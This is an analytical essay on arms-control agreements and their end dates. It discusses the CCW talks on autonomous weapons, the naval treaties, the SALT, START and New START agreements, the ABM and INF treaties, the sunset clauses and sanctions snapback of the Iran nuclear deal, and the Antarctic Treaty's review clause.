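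At mid-conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all of them were CCW parties, they made up more than three quarters of the membership, enough to win a two-thirds vote of the kind the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view is reasonable, because the group now has to draft an instrument instead of listing what one might contain, and the fifth protocol also began as an "instrument". But in 2002 the parties had at least agreed to negotiate, and Russia presumably fought over the word "negotiate" in 2026 because it expected it to matter.

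### The talks and the technology since 2017

In 2017, the year the expert group first met, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that Maven, by then a targeting system built by Palantir, had helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in a day at the start of its war with Iran that February. Over the same nine years, the expert group moved from exploring options to preparing to draft a text.

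Other developments in autonomous weapons came between review conferences. UN investigators reported in 2021 that an attack drone capable of operating autonomously had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before. In August 2023, three months before the parties asked for "elements", the Pentagon announced a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By August 2026 the press had reported civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

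These events are evidence of different things. Maven helps people choose targets, and Swissinfo notes that such use does not rule out human control. Swissinfo also reports that in August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm whether anyone had ever used a fully autonomous weapon. Yet the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published the same month, calls these weapons "already a reality". The two accounts may differ because they define the weapons differently, since a broad definition also covers missile defences that have fired automatically for decades. It is also hard to tell from a wreck whether a person or a program chose the target.

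The comparison with blinding lasers is still discouraging. Governments banned those before armies depended on them, but with each year of talks on autonomous weapons, more armed forces acquire equipment and tactics that a ban would take away.

### Did the review date help?

The approaching review gave supporters a deadline to work towards. They gathered signatures, wrote two detailed mandates and had the expert group's report by September. Without that deadline, the group might have kept revising its draft indefinitely.

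The date also gave governments a reason to wait. The parties can authorise negotiations at any annual meeting, as they did in 2002, and in 2024 Switzerland reminded the group that its mandate required results as quickly as possible. The 42 states that were ready to negotiate in September 2025 put their case to that November's annual meeting, which the parties had cut to one day and which ended after 31 minutes. Attention then turned to the review conference a year later. But the United States and Russia would probably have objected in 2025 as well, so the review cycle may have delayed the talks by about a year, and the consensus rule by much more.

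The deadline also weakened the bargaining position of those who wanted a treaty. The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so a conference without agreement could have ended the talks altogether. Supporters of a treaty feared that outcome far more than Russia did, and they made nearly all the concessions on the last night. Russia needed nothing from the CCW in 2026, whereas the nuclear powers at the 1995 NPT conference wanted the NPT extended and had to offer something in return.

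The new mandate's end in 2028 will create the same imbalance unless supporters can credibly threaten to negotiate elsewhere. Before the review, Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, but states accepted one. Løvold concludes that supporters must now negotiate outside the CCW. They probably have the votes to do so in the General Assembly, though a treaty made there would almost certainly lack Russia, the United States and Israel at first.

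Such a treaty might still discourage other countries from buying or using these weapons, as the mine ban did. The effect could be weaker, because a mine is recognisable and an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely controlled one only in its software.

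## Arms treaties with expiry dates, from the naval treaties to New START

The CCW's existing protocols have no end date, so they will stay in force even if the talks on autonomous weapons run out of time in 2028. Treaties that limit the size of rival arsenals often have end dates, as did the interwar naval treaties and every agreement that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 1972 to 2026. The same two countries also made permanent treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, which allows a comparison between treaties with and without end dates.

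### The Washington Naval Treaty

Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race to build capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships. Each accepted a limit on total tonnage.

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
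| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years. Japan had to accept 60% of the capital ship tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain. In return, those two countries agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Without them, their fleets would find it harder to fight near Japan.

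The text of the Washington Naval Treaty in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets no final date, although many accounts say that the treaty expired in 1936. Under Article XXIII, any of the five parties could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, but the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. A government that wanted it to end on that date therefore had to give notice by the last day of 1934.

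The Washington treaty also let any power call a conference if it thought a change of circumstances had affected its security, and required the United States to arrange one after eight years to consider new technology. A conference in London in 1930 in effect replaced that technical review. The Washington treaty had limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies had been competing in cruisers instead. In London, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to cap their cruiser fleets too.

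The 1930 treaty had a firmer end date. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, it ran until 31 December 1936 and required the parties to meet in 1935 to draft a successor. Only Part IV, which covered submarine attacks on merchant ships, had no time limit.

Japan gave notice under the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the ratios and considered it "inadmissible" for the treaty to continue. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Hull (1934) replied for the United States in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that any nation could decline to renew a treaty, and that two years remained for negotiation. But he rejected equal fleets because countries had different defensive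 needs. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) pointed out that Japan could have sought new terms at the coming conference without ending the treaty.

The London naval conference opened in December 1935. Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy, and walked out on 15 January 1936 after the American delegate, Davis, rejected it (Davis, 1936). The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that the reaction was muted, partly because American and British leaders were sure they could win a shipbuilding race.

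The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that March. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that it dropped limits on total tonnage. The parties kept limits on individual ships and agreed to give each other details of new ships at least four months before starting construction. They also lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches, but it would return to 16 if any Washington power had not accepted the change by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and in 1938 the three parties raised the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The treaty was due to run until the end of 1942, but war cut it short.

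In 1934, Japanese designers began work on battleships far larger than the Washington treaty allowed. The first, the *Yamato*, displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Construction started in November 1937, less than a year after the treaty ended. Thomas Graham later feared that governments would make similar preparations if they expected the NPT to expire.

### SALT and START I

The first limits on long-range nuclear weapons came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In the Interim Agreement of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years, or until a fuller agreement replaced the freeze. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers, which the United States could accept more easily because it was temporary. Neither side had inspectors on the other's territory, so both relied on satellites and other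 surveillance.

The planned successor, SALT II, was not ready when the agreement ended in October 1977. Both governments announced that they would keep to the old limits while they negotiated, and they did.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979, and it was to run until 31 December 1985. It capped each side at 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The treaty never entered into force, but both governments largely observed its numerical limits. President Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, continued this policy after the treaty would have expired. He abandoned the policy in May 1986, citing Soviet violations, and the United States exceeded one of the limits that November.

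START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, was the first of these treaties to enter into force with extensive on-site inspections. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and ran for 15 years from December 1994. The parties could extend it by five years at a time.

START I's planned successor, START II, never entered into force. In 2002 the American and Russian presidents signed a short treaty that required each side to cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. It provided for no inspections, so the two governments still needed those under START I.

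By 2009 neither government wanted to extend START I unchanged. Russia wanted to end some of the monitoring, including the permanent American presence at its Votkinsk missile factory. Talks on a replacement began that spring but were unfinished when START I expired on 5 December. The two presidents promised to keep cooperating in the spirit of the old treaty, but inspections stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) quotes Michael Elliott, a military representative at the talks, who warned that without inspections, intelligence estimates become less precise and commanders ask for more weapons. Inspections did not resume until April 2011, two months after New START entered into force.

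Numerical limits are easy to keep informally because each side can watch the other's missiles from space. Inspections are much harder to continue without a treaty because they require visas, agreed procedures and legal protection for the inspectors.

### New START from 2011 to 2025

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also set a limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, to stop either side from keeping spare launchers for a rapid build-up. Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged data regularly.

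President Trump tried to use New START's first expiry date, 5 February 2021, as leverage. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he offered a short extension in late 2020 if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures. Russia refused. It could wait because Joe Biden, who had won the presidential election, was willing to extend the treaty without these conditions. The two governments completed a five-year extension on 3 February, two days before the deadline. The treaty allowed only one extension, so any further binding limits would need a new agreement.

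By then, the inspections had stopped. Both sides had paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, which contained no provision for suspension. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and he wanted future talks to include Britain and France. *Russia cannot ignore NATO nuclear capability, Putin says* (Associated Press, 2023) reports his argument that Russia had to take account of all of NATO's nuclear forces.

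Russia stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind. In June 2023, the Biden administration offered talks without conditions on what would follow New START (Madhani, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*, 2023). Russia would not separate arms control from the rest of its relationship with the United States, including the war in Ukraine.

The numerical limits held up better than the inspections. After Russia suspended New START, the United States found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. It had to rely on intelligence because Russia no longer supplied data under the treaty.

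### The end of New START in February 2026

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. This would have been an informal arrangement without verification, although some reports called it an extension. Trump said it sounded like a good idea. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Russia had still received no formal answer on 4 February, the day before expiry. American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed observing the limits for six months. The Kremlin confirmed these discussions but American officials did not, and no agreement followed.

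On the day New START expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". He complained that the old one was "badly negotiated" and that Russia was "grossly" violating it (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, gave more detailed reasons the next day. New START did not cover Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons or all its new types of delivery system, and it left out China, whose arsenal is growing quickly.

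The complaint about violations is fair on inspections and data, but much weaker on the number of weapons. The gaps in coverage were a good reason to want a different treaty, but not alone a reason to refuse a pause, during which the two sides could have negotiated one. A better explanation is that the administration wanted to be free to add warheads because of China. DiNanno pointed out that the United States had spare nuclear capacity it could use if the president ordered it.

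Russia blames the American position for the end of New START. *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Russia's ambassador in Geneva made this argument, citing spare capacity. The argument leaves out Russia's own part, since its 2025 offer would have kept the limits on American weapons without restoring the inspections Russia had blocked.

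The Federation of American Scientists describes the result as the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons. Strictly, no such cap was in force between 1977 and 1994 either, though both governments observed limits they had negotiated for roughly the first half of that period.

### Forces and talks since the expiry

Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov promised in February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Outsiders now have little official information for checking either side. The last figures published under the treaty were 1,549 deployed warheads for Russia in September 2022 and 1,419 for the United States in March 2023. Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) puts the American total higher, at more than 1,550, probably because the treaty counted each bomber as only one warhead.

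Both countries could deploy more weapons without building new missiles or bombers, by using stored warheads. The Federation of American Scientists gives these estimates:

| Force | Possible American increase | Possible Russian increase |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | About 400 warheads |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 warheads, realistically | 200 to 300 warheads |
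| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Hundreds of weapons |

Loading the bombers could take days or weeks, while changes to submarines would take many months. Using all of this capacity could nearly double both deployed arsenals, though the Federation thinks that is highly unlikely.

The United States had started preparing before the treaty ended. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START. The work was to begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty expired.

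American experts disagree about whether more warheads would help. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the limits were outdated and that a modest increase was needed to cover new targets in China. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, replied that Russia and China would increase their forces too, leaving the United States with the same problem. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, has warned that Russia could add warheads faster.

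The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may be a small sign of flexibility. But Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the next day that there were no grounds to expect formal two-way or three-way talks (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). The December editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) confirms that no negotiations are under way.

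### Two permanent treaties that ended anyway

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement in 1972, restricted defences against long-range missiles. It had no expiry date, but it required a review every five years and allowed withdrawal with six months' notice. In 1974 the parties amended it to reduce the permitted defence sites from two each to one.

While negotiating the permanent Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States tried to tie it to progress beyond the temporary Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. It declared that it might have grounds to withdraw if it and the Soviet Union did not agree on fuller limits on those weapons within five years. That deadline passed in 1977 without a withdrawal. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 because he wanted to build defences against smaller missile powers and terrorists,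 and the treaty ended in June 2002.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The ban was permanent, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, after 13 years. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left that August. Russia then declared a moratorium on deploying such missiles, which NATO dismissed because it believed Russia had already deployed some. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025.

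| Treaty | Planned duration | How it ended | What outlived it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then until two years after notice | Notice from Japan | Limits on individual ships, in a new treaty without Japan |
| Interim Agreement | Five years | Expired in 1977 | The limits, informally |
| SALT II | To the end of 1985 | Never entered into force | Most limits, informally, until 1986 |
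| START I | 15 years | Expired in 2009 | A general promise of cooperation; no inspections |
| New START | Ten years, plus up to five | Expired in 2026 | A conditional Russian promise; no inspections |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | American withdrawal in 2002 | Nothing binding |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | American withdrawal in 2019 | A disputed Russian moratorium |

### Do expiry dates force renegotiation?

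Naval and nuclear arms treaties reached expiry dates in 1936, 1977, 1985, 2009, 2021 and 2026. A binding continuation was in force on time only in 2021, when New START was extended with its terms unchanged. The naval treaty signed in 1936 entered into force seven months after the old limits ended. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II twenty months after the 1977 expiry, and New START took effect fourteen months after START I expired.

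Expiry dates led to talks more reliably than to agreements. The 1930 naval treaty required a conference in 1935, and the parties held it. The approaching end of START I helped produce New START, a complicated treaty that governments negotiated in about a year. This is the best example in favour of a deadline, but the Obama administration also wanted better relations with Russia and might have sought new cuts without one. As New START's own expiry in 2026 approached, governments did not even open formal negotiations.

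Governments can also revise a treaty without a deadline, as they did with the ABM Treaty in 1974. When both sides want to keep the limits, they can disregard an expiry date, as they did in 1977. An expiry date seems most useful when both sides already want a new agreement but would otherwise put off the difficult decisions.

### Do expiry dates offer a free way out?

Letting a treaty expire is easier than withdrawing from it. When New START expired in 2026, the United States did not have to give notice or identify extraordinary events that justified leaving, as the treaty's withdrawal clause would have required. In January Trump could simply say, "If it expires, it expires." Japan, by contrast, had to give public notice under the Washington treaty. It tried to persuade the other powers to give notice jointly, which suggests that it didn't want to bear the blame alone.

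Withdrawing from a permanent treaty required the United States to make and defend a decision, but it suffered no severe diplomatic penalty for leaving either the ABM Treaty or the INF Treaty. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had not entered into force. America's NATO allies supported its withdrawal from the INF Treaty because they accepted that Russia had broken it.

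When a treaty expires, a state also loses the limits on the other side. Russia and the United States may now both deploy more warheads. For Japan this was the most damaging consequence, since American industry could build far more ships than Japan's once the ratios had gone. An expiry date mainly makes it politically easier to leave a treaty, but it does not lessen the military consequences, which a government may misjudge.

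### Does permanence protect a treaty?

The two permanent treaties lasted longer than any of the fixed-term ones. The ABM Treaty was in force for almost 30 years and the INF Treaty for just over 31, compared with 15 each for START I and New START and about 13 for the Washington treaty. But START I and New START together covered the 31 years from December 1994 to February 2026, except for a fourteen-month gap. Two successive temporary treaties therefore limited arms for about as long as a permanent one, and New START set lower limits than START I.

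Permanence probably helped the ABM Treaty most in the 1980s. Reagan planned large missile defences that the treaty prohibited, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk. If the treaty had needed renewal in 1984, the two governments might well have failed to agree. Because it continued automatically, either government would have had to withdraw to end it, and neither did so that decade.

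The INF Treaty is weaker evidence for permanence because the parties finished its most demanding work, destroying the missiles, within three years. After that they only had to refrain from building new ones. The treaty may have lasted just as much because neither side badly needed such missiles in the 1990s. It collapsed despite having no end date, after Russia came to want some and the United States saw China building large numbers of them.

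### The expiry date or the relationship?

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, before it gave notice to end the Washington treaty. Its navy wanted equality, which the Americans and British would not grant. The treaty's expiry date affected when Japan gave notice but did not cause that disagreement. The deadline also mattered little, since the treaty would end two years after notice and a month's delay in giving notice would have extended it by only a month.

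New START allows a closer comparison because it reached two expiry dates. Relations between the United States and Russia were already poor in 2021, but Biden wanted to keep the limits, and the two countries extended the treaty. By 2026 they had spent four years on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine, and the American president disliked the treaty. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names the war and American concern about China's build-up as key obstacles to prolonging it. Extension was also legally easier in 2021, when the presidents could do it by exchanging notes. By 2026 they had no extension left, and a new treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

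Worsening relations clearly explain the loss of verification under New START, since inspections stopped almost six years before the treaty ended and Russia stopped sharing data three years before. They also explain most of the failure to negotiate a successor. The expiry date explains why the legal limits ended on 5 February 2026, and perhaps why they ended at all.

If New START had been permanent, Trump would have had to withdraw from it to end it. He might have done so, as he had left the INF Treaty in 2019. But his remark about letting New START expire sounds more like indifference than determination, and he had at first welcomed Putin's offer to keep the limits. A permanent New START might therefore still have been in force in December 2026, with the same legal limits but no inspections.

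## The staged end dates of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

Iran concluded the 2015 nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The deal's limits were due to end in stages over 25 years, whereas New START's limits all ended on one day. The deal was a political agreement, not a treaty. Weybrecht (2015), in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, quotes an official letter describing it as "not a signed document". UN Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and set binding rules on UN sanctions.

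### The timetable

Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to a few per cent can fuel a power station, but a bomb usually needs about 90%.

The end dates of most of the nuclear limits are counted from January 2016, when the deal took full effect, and those of the UN measures from 18 October 2015. The table follows the deal's text, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), and The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*. The Iran Primer lists the resolution's expiry as January 2026, but the correct date is October 2025.

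| Date | What was due to end or change |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN restrictions on arms sales to and from Iran |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on missile technology; further American and European sanctions |
| 2024 | Iran could start making advanced centrifuges, without their rotors, and test up to 30 at a time |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including its procedure for restoring sanctions; the remaining EU nuclear sanctions |
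| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges at the Natanz plant; many limits on developing advanced models |
| January 2031 | The caps of 3.67% on enrichment and 300 kg on the stockpile; the bans on enriching uranium at the Fordow plant and on extracting plutonium from used fuel |
| January 2036 | Monitoring of key centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

Some duties had no end date. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed not to do certain work that could help design one, such as simulating a nuclear explosion on a computer. The NPT does not list such work. Iran also agreed to tell inspectors about new nuclear facilities at an early stage for as long as its ordinary inspection agreement lasted.

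The Security Council was to close its file on Iran's nuclear programme in October 2025, but E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Annex V*, which sets out the sequence of steps, specifies that other commitments in the deal would continue beyond the termination dates.

The deal also required ministers to meet at least every two years to review progress and make decisions by consensus, so any participant could have blocked a change to the dates.

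### Why the negotiators accepted end dates

Iran would not accept permanent limits that applied to no other member of the NPT. Brookings' *False flag*, published during the talks in March 2015, argued that insisting on them would end the negotiations. It pointed out that American arms treaties often had end dates, and that even the United Arab Emirates, a U.S. partner, had given up enrichment for only 30 years.

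The idea of temporary limits predates the Obama administration. In 2006 the six powers offered Iran an agreement whose terms they would review once inspectors had resolved their concerns and found no undeclared nuclear activity. An interim deal in 2013, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, provided for a final stage lasting "for a period to be agreed upon". The United States wanted that period to be long, and its chief negotiator, Wendy Sherman, spoke to the Senate in 2014 of intrusive inspections over "a very long duration of time", according to Brookings.

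Between 2006 and 2015 the negotiators replaced a condition with a set of dates. They kept a condition only for early sanctions relief, which was due in October 2023 but would come sooner if inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The six powers expected to gain confidence in Iran gradually, much as states learn during the trial period in Koremenos's model, but the limits would end even if what they learnt did not reassure them.

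Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted the limits to stay until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening to destroy Israel. *False flag* argued that this amounted to demanding regime change. A condition based on inspectors' findings would have been more modest, but Iran might still have feared that its opponents would never accept the condition as met.

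### Did the deal only postpone the problem?

The argument over the end dates centred on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In Brookings' *Debating the Iran nuclear deal* (2015), a former American negotiator estimated that breakout time would be a year or more for the first decade, then perhaps half a year until year 14. Between years 15 and 20 it would probably fall to a few weeks.

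Critics concluded that the deal would only delay an Iranian bomb. Mark Dubowitz, a prominent opponent, argued in Brown Political Review that Iran could comply fully, "wait patiently" for the restrictions to expire, and still end up close to a weapon. By then, he argued, foreign investment would have made Iran richer and less vulnerable to sanctions, and its larger nuclear programme would be harder to bomb.

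Defenders replied that the limits gained time and that inspectors would still be there to give warning after the limits ended. The former negotiator would have preferred longer limits but thought the United States could deter Iran with the threat of force. He also thought Iran might not want a bomb, because American intelligence agencies had judged since 2007 that its leaders had not decided to build one.

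Supporters and critics of the deal both oversimplified its timetable in public. Secretary of State John Kerry claimed that the agreement "never sunsets", but a fact-check in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *The nuclear agreement with Iran "never sunsets"*, found this not entirely accurate. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Nuclear Deal 'Sunset' Gets Scrutiny* pointed out that Netanyahu and Kerry's successor, Rex Tillerson, talked as if a single clause ended everything.

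Defenders and critics of the deal largely agreed about what Iran would be able to do after 15 years, but disagreed about whether inspections and deterrence would then be enough. A weakness in the defenders' case was that Iran had agreed only provisionally to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Iran would "seek" its parliament's approval in 2023, and parliament could refuse. The critics had no plan for permanent limits that Iran was likely to accept, and without a deal Iran could have expanded its programme at once.

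### The American withdrawal in 2018

The end dates were one of President Trump's main complaints about the deal. In January 2018 he called for American legislation with new conditions that "must have no expiration date", according to the White House, and sought a supplementary agreement with European allies. When he withdrew from the deal on 8 May, he called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" (The Iran Primer's *Exiting the Deal Part 1*). He also objected to Iran's missiles, its support for terrorism and the money it had gained from sanctions relief, so longer limits alone might not have satisfied him.

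None of the limits had expired by then, and inspectors had verified that Iran was complying, as the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* notes. The cap on centrifuges had more than seven years left, and the caps on enrichment and the stockpile had more than twelve. Iran began breaching its obligations in July 2019. Trump's attempt to avoid a future expiry therefore led to the loss of the limits much sooner.

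The United States could leave easily because the deal had no withdrawal clause requiring notice or extraordinary events. Weybrecht had warned in 2015 that the next president could lawfully repudiate it. Sherman recalled in *How We Got the Iran Deal* that she had expected the greatest threat to be Iranian violations, not an American president.

LobeLog's *Iran and the Nuclear Sunset Clauses* argued that states' interests, not "the fine print in a sunset clause", would decide whether the limits lasted. This was true of the nuclear limits, but the dates for UN sanctions had more effect because they still applied after the deal had broken down.

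In August 2020 the Security Council voted down an American proposal to extend the arms restrictions, which expired that October. The missile restrictions ended in October 2023, although Iran was by then far outside the nuclear limits. Davenport (2023), in *UN Missile Sanctions on Iran Expire*, reports that 48 states promised to keep countering Iran's missile activities. The European Union and the United States also kept sanctions they had been due to lift. Losing the UN restrictions may have made little practical difference, since Iran had long ignored them.

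### How sanctions could return

The deal's designers had to deal with the veto. Russia or China could have blocked any new resolution punishing Iran, so the procedure for restoring sanctions, known as snapback, reversed the question before the Council. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) sets out the steps:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
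2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return automatically after the thirtieth day.

A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them. The United States tried to start the procedure in 2020, but most of the Council refused to recognise its right to do so after it had left the deal, according to Iran Watch's *U.N. Ban on Iran Arms Transfers and Sanctions Snapback*.

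Under paragraph 8 of Security Council Resolution 2231, the resolution would end on 18 October 2025, along with its procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Under paragraph 9, it would not end if sanctions had already returned. Because the procedure took 30 days, a government that wanted to use it had to notify the Council by mid-September.

### The decision of August 2025

France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, were the Western states still in the deal. After 18 October, they would have needed nine votes in the Security Council, and no Russian or Chinese veto, to impose any UN sanctions on Iran. This deadline meant they could no longer hold the threat of sanctions in reserve, and it gave Iran a reason to delay until it passed.

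In August 2025, the E3 wrote to the UN that they would act unless Iran agreed to a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or accepted their offer of an extension (E3, 2025). *Europeans Launch UN Sanctions Process on Iran, Letter Says* (Irish, Hafezi and Nichols, 2025) reports that they had been negotiating with Iran since mid-June. They notified the Council on 28 August.

Besides the deal's end dates, the E3 ministers cited Iran's highly enriched uranium, which they said amounted to more than nine "significant quantities", each roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors could not account for this uranium and were not monitoring important sites.

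Russia and China proposed extending the deal's ten-year term to 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). Both camps had suggested more time but never agreed on an extension.

| Date in 2025 | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Continue the sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September | Adopt the Russian-Chinese extension | 4 | 9 | 2 |

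Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to continue sanctions relief, UN News reported. The United Nations says the old sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the resolution was due to end. They included the arms and missile embargoes that had lapsed in 2020 and 2023, according to SIPRI.

### The Iranian, Russian and Chinese objections

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the E3 had skipped the deal's own dispute procedure, which sent complaints first to a joint commission and allowed an appeal to ministers or an advisory board. The E3 said they had started that procedure earlier, but Russia and China rejected this. In a letter circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran added that the Europeans had no right to complain because they had broken their own commitments, and said that Russia and China agreed.

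The E3 have the better case under the resolution, which requires only a notification from a participating state and "encourages" use of the dispute procedure. Iran's objection has more support in the deal, which called for a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure.

In a joint letter quoted in Iran Daily's *Iran, China, Russia affirm termination of UNSC Resolution 2231*, the three governments also argue that paragraph 8 ended every provision of the resolution after 18 October 2025. The E3 (2025) replied that they themselves had followed the resolution "to the letter". The expiry date cannot settle this dispute, because under paragraph 9 the resolution did not expire if the September restoration was valid.

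Iran went further and declared that the restrictions on its nuclear programme had also ended that day (Iran Watch's *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025)). This claim conflicts with the deal's timetable, in which the main limits ran until 2026 or 2031. The American withdrawal gave Iran a stronger argument, since the deal records Iran's warning that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

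In 2026, Council members still disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force, as well as whether they were wise. China's representative said the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, while France and Britain treated the sanctions as back in force. The United States complained that two members were blocking a report from the sanctions committee, according to UN Press.

### What the end dates do not explain

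The E3 acted after the American and Israeli bombing of June 2025. War began in February 2026 and paused with a ceasefire in April. In June, Iran and the United States agreed to negotiate a nuclear settlement by 17 August, but they made too little progress. The dispute also contributed to the failure of that year's NPT conference. On 7 December, Iran's atomic chief said that no inspectors were in the country and that the supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026).

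The expiry date explains why the E3 acted in August 2025 rather than later, but not why they wanted sanctions. Without that date, they might have continued talks and kept sanctions as a threat. Nobody can know whether those talks would have succeeded, and the sequence of events does not show that restoring sanctions led to the war five months later.

The deal broke down before its main nuclear end dates could be tested. By January 2026, when the cap on centrifuges was due to end, Iran had not observed the deal's limits for years, and bombing had damaged its plants. It is therefore unknown whether Iran would have complied patiently and then expanded its program, as Dubowitz expected, or whether inspections and deterrence would have held it back, as the deal's defenders expected.

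## The unused review clauses of the Antarctic Treaty and its Protocol

The Antarctic Treaty has permitted a review since June 1991, but no government has requested one. The treaty's environmental protocol has a similar clause that takes effect in 2048, and many people wrongly believe that the protocol's ban on mining ends that year.

Twelve states signed the treaty in December 1959. It reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, bans military bases and weapons tests, opens every station to inspection and has no end date. The consultative parties make the decisions. They are the twelve original members and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. They numbered 29 in 2024, half of the current membership of 58.

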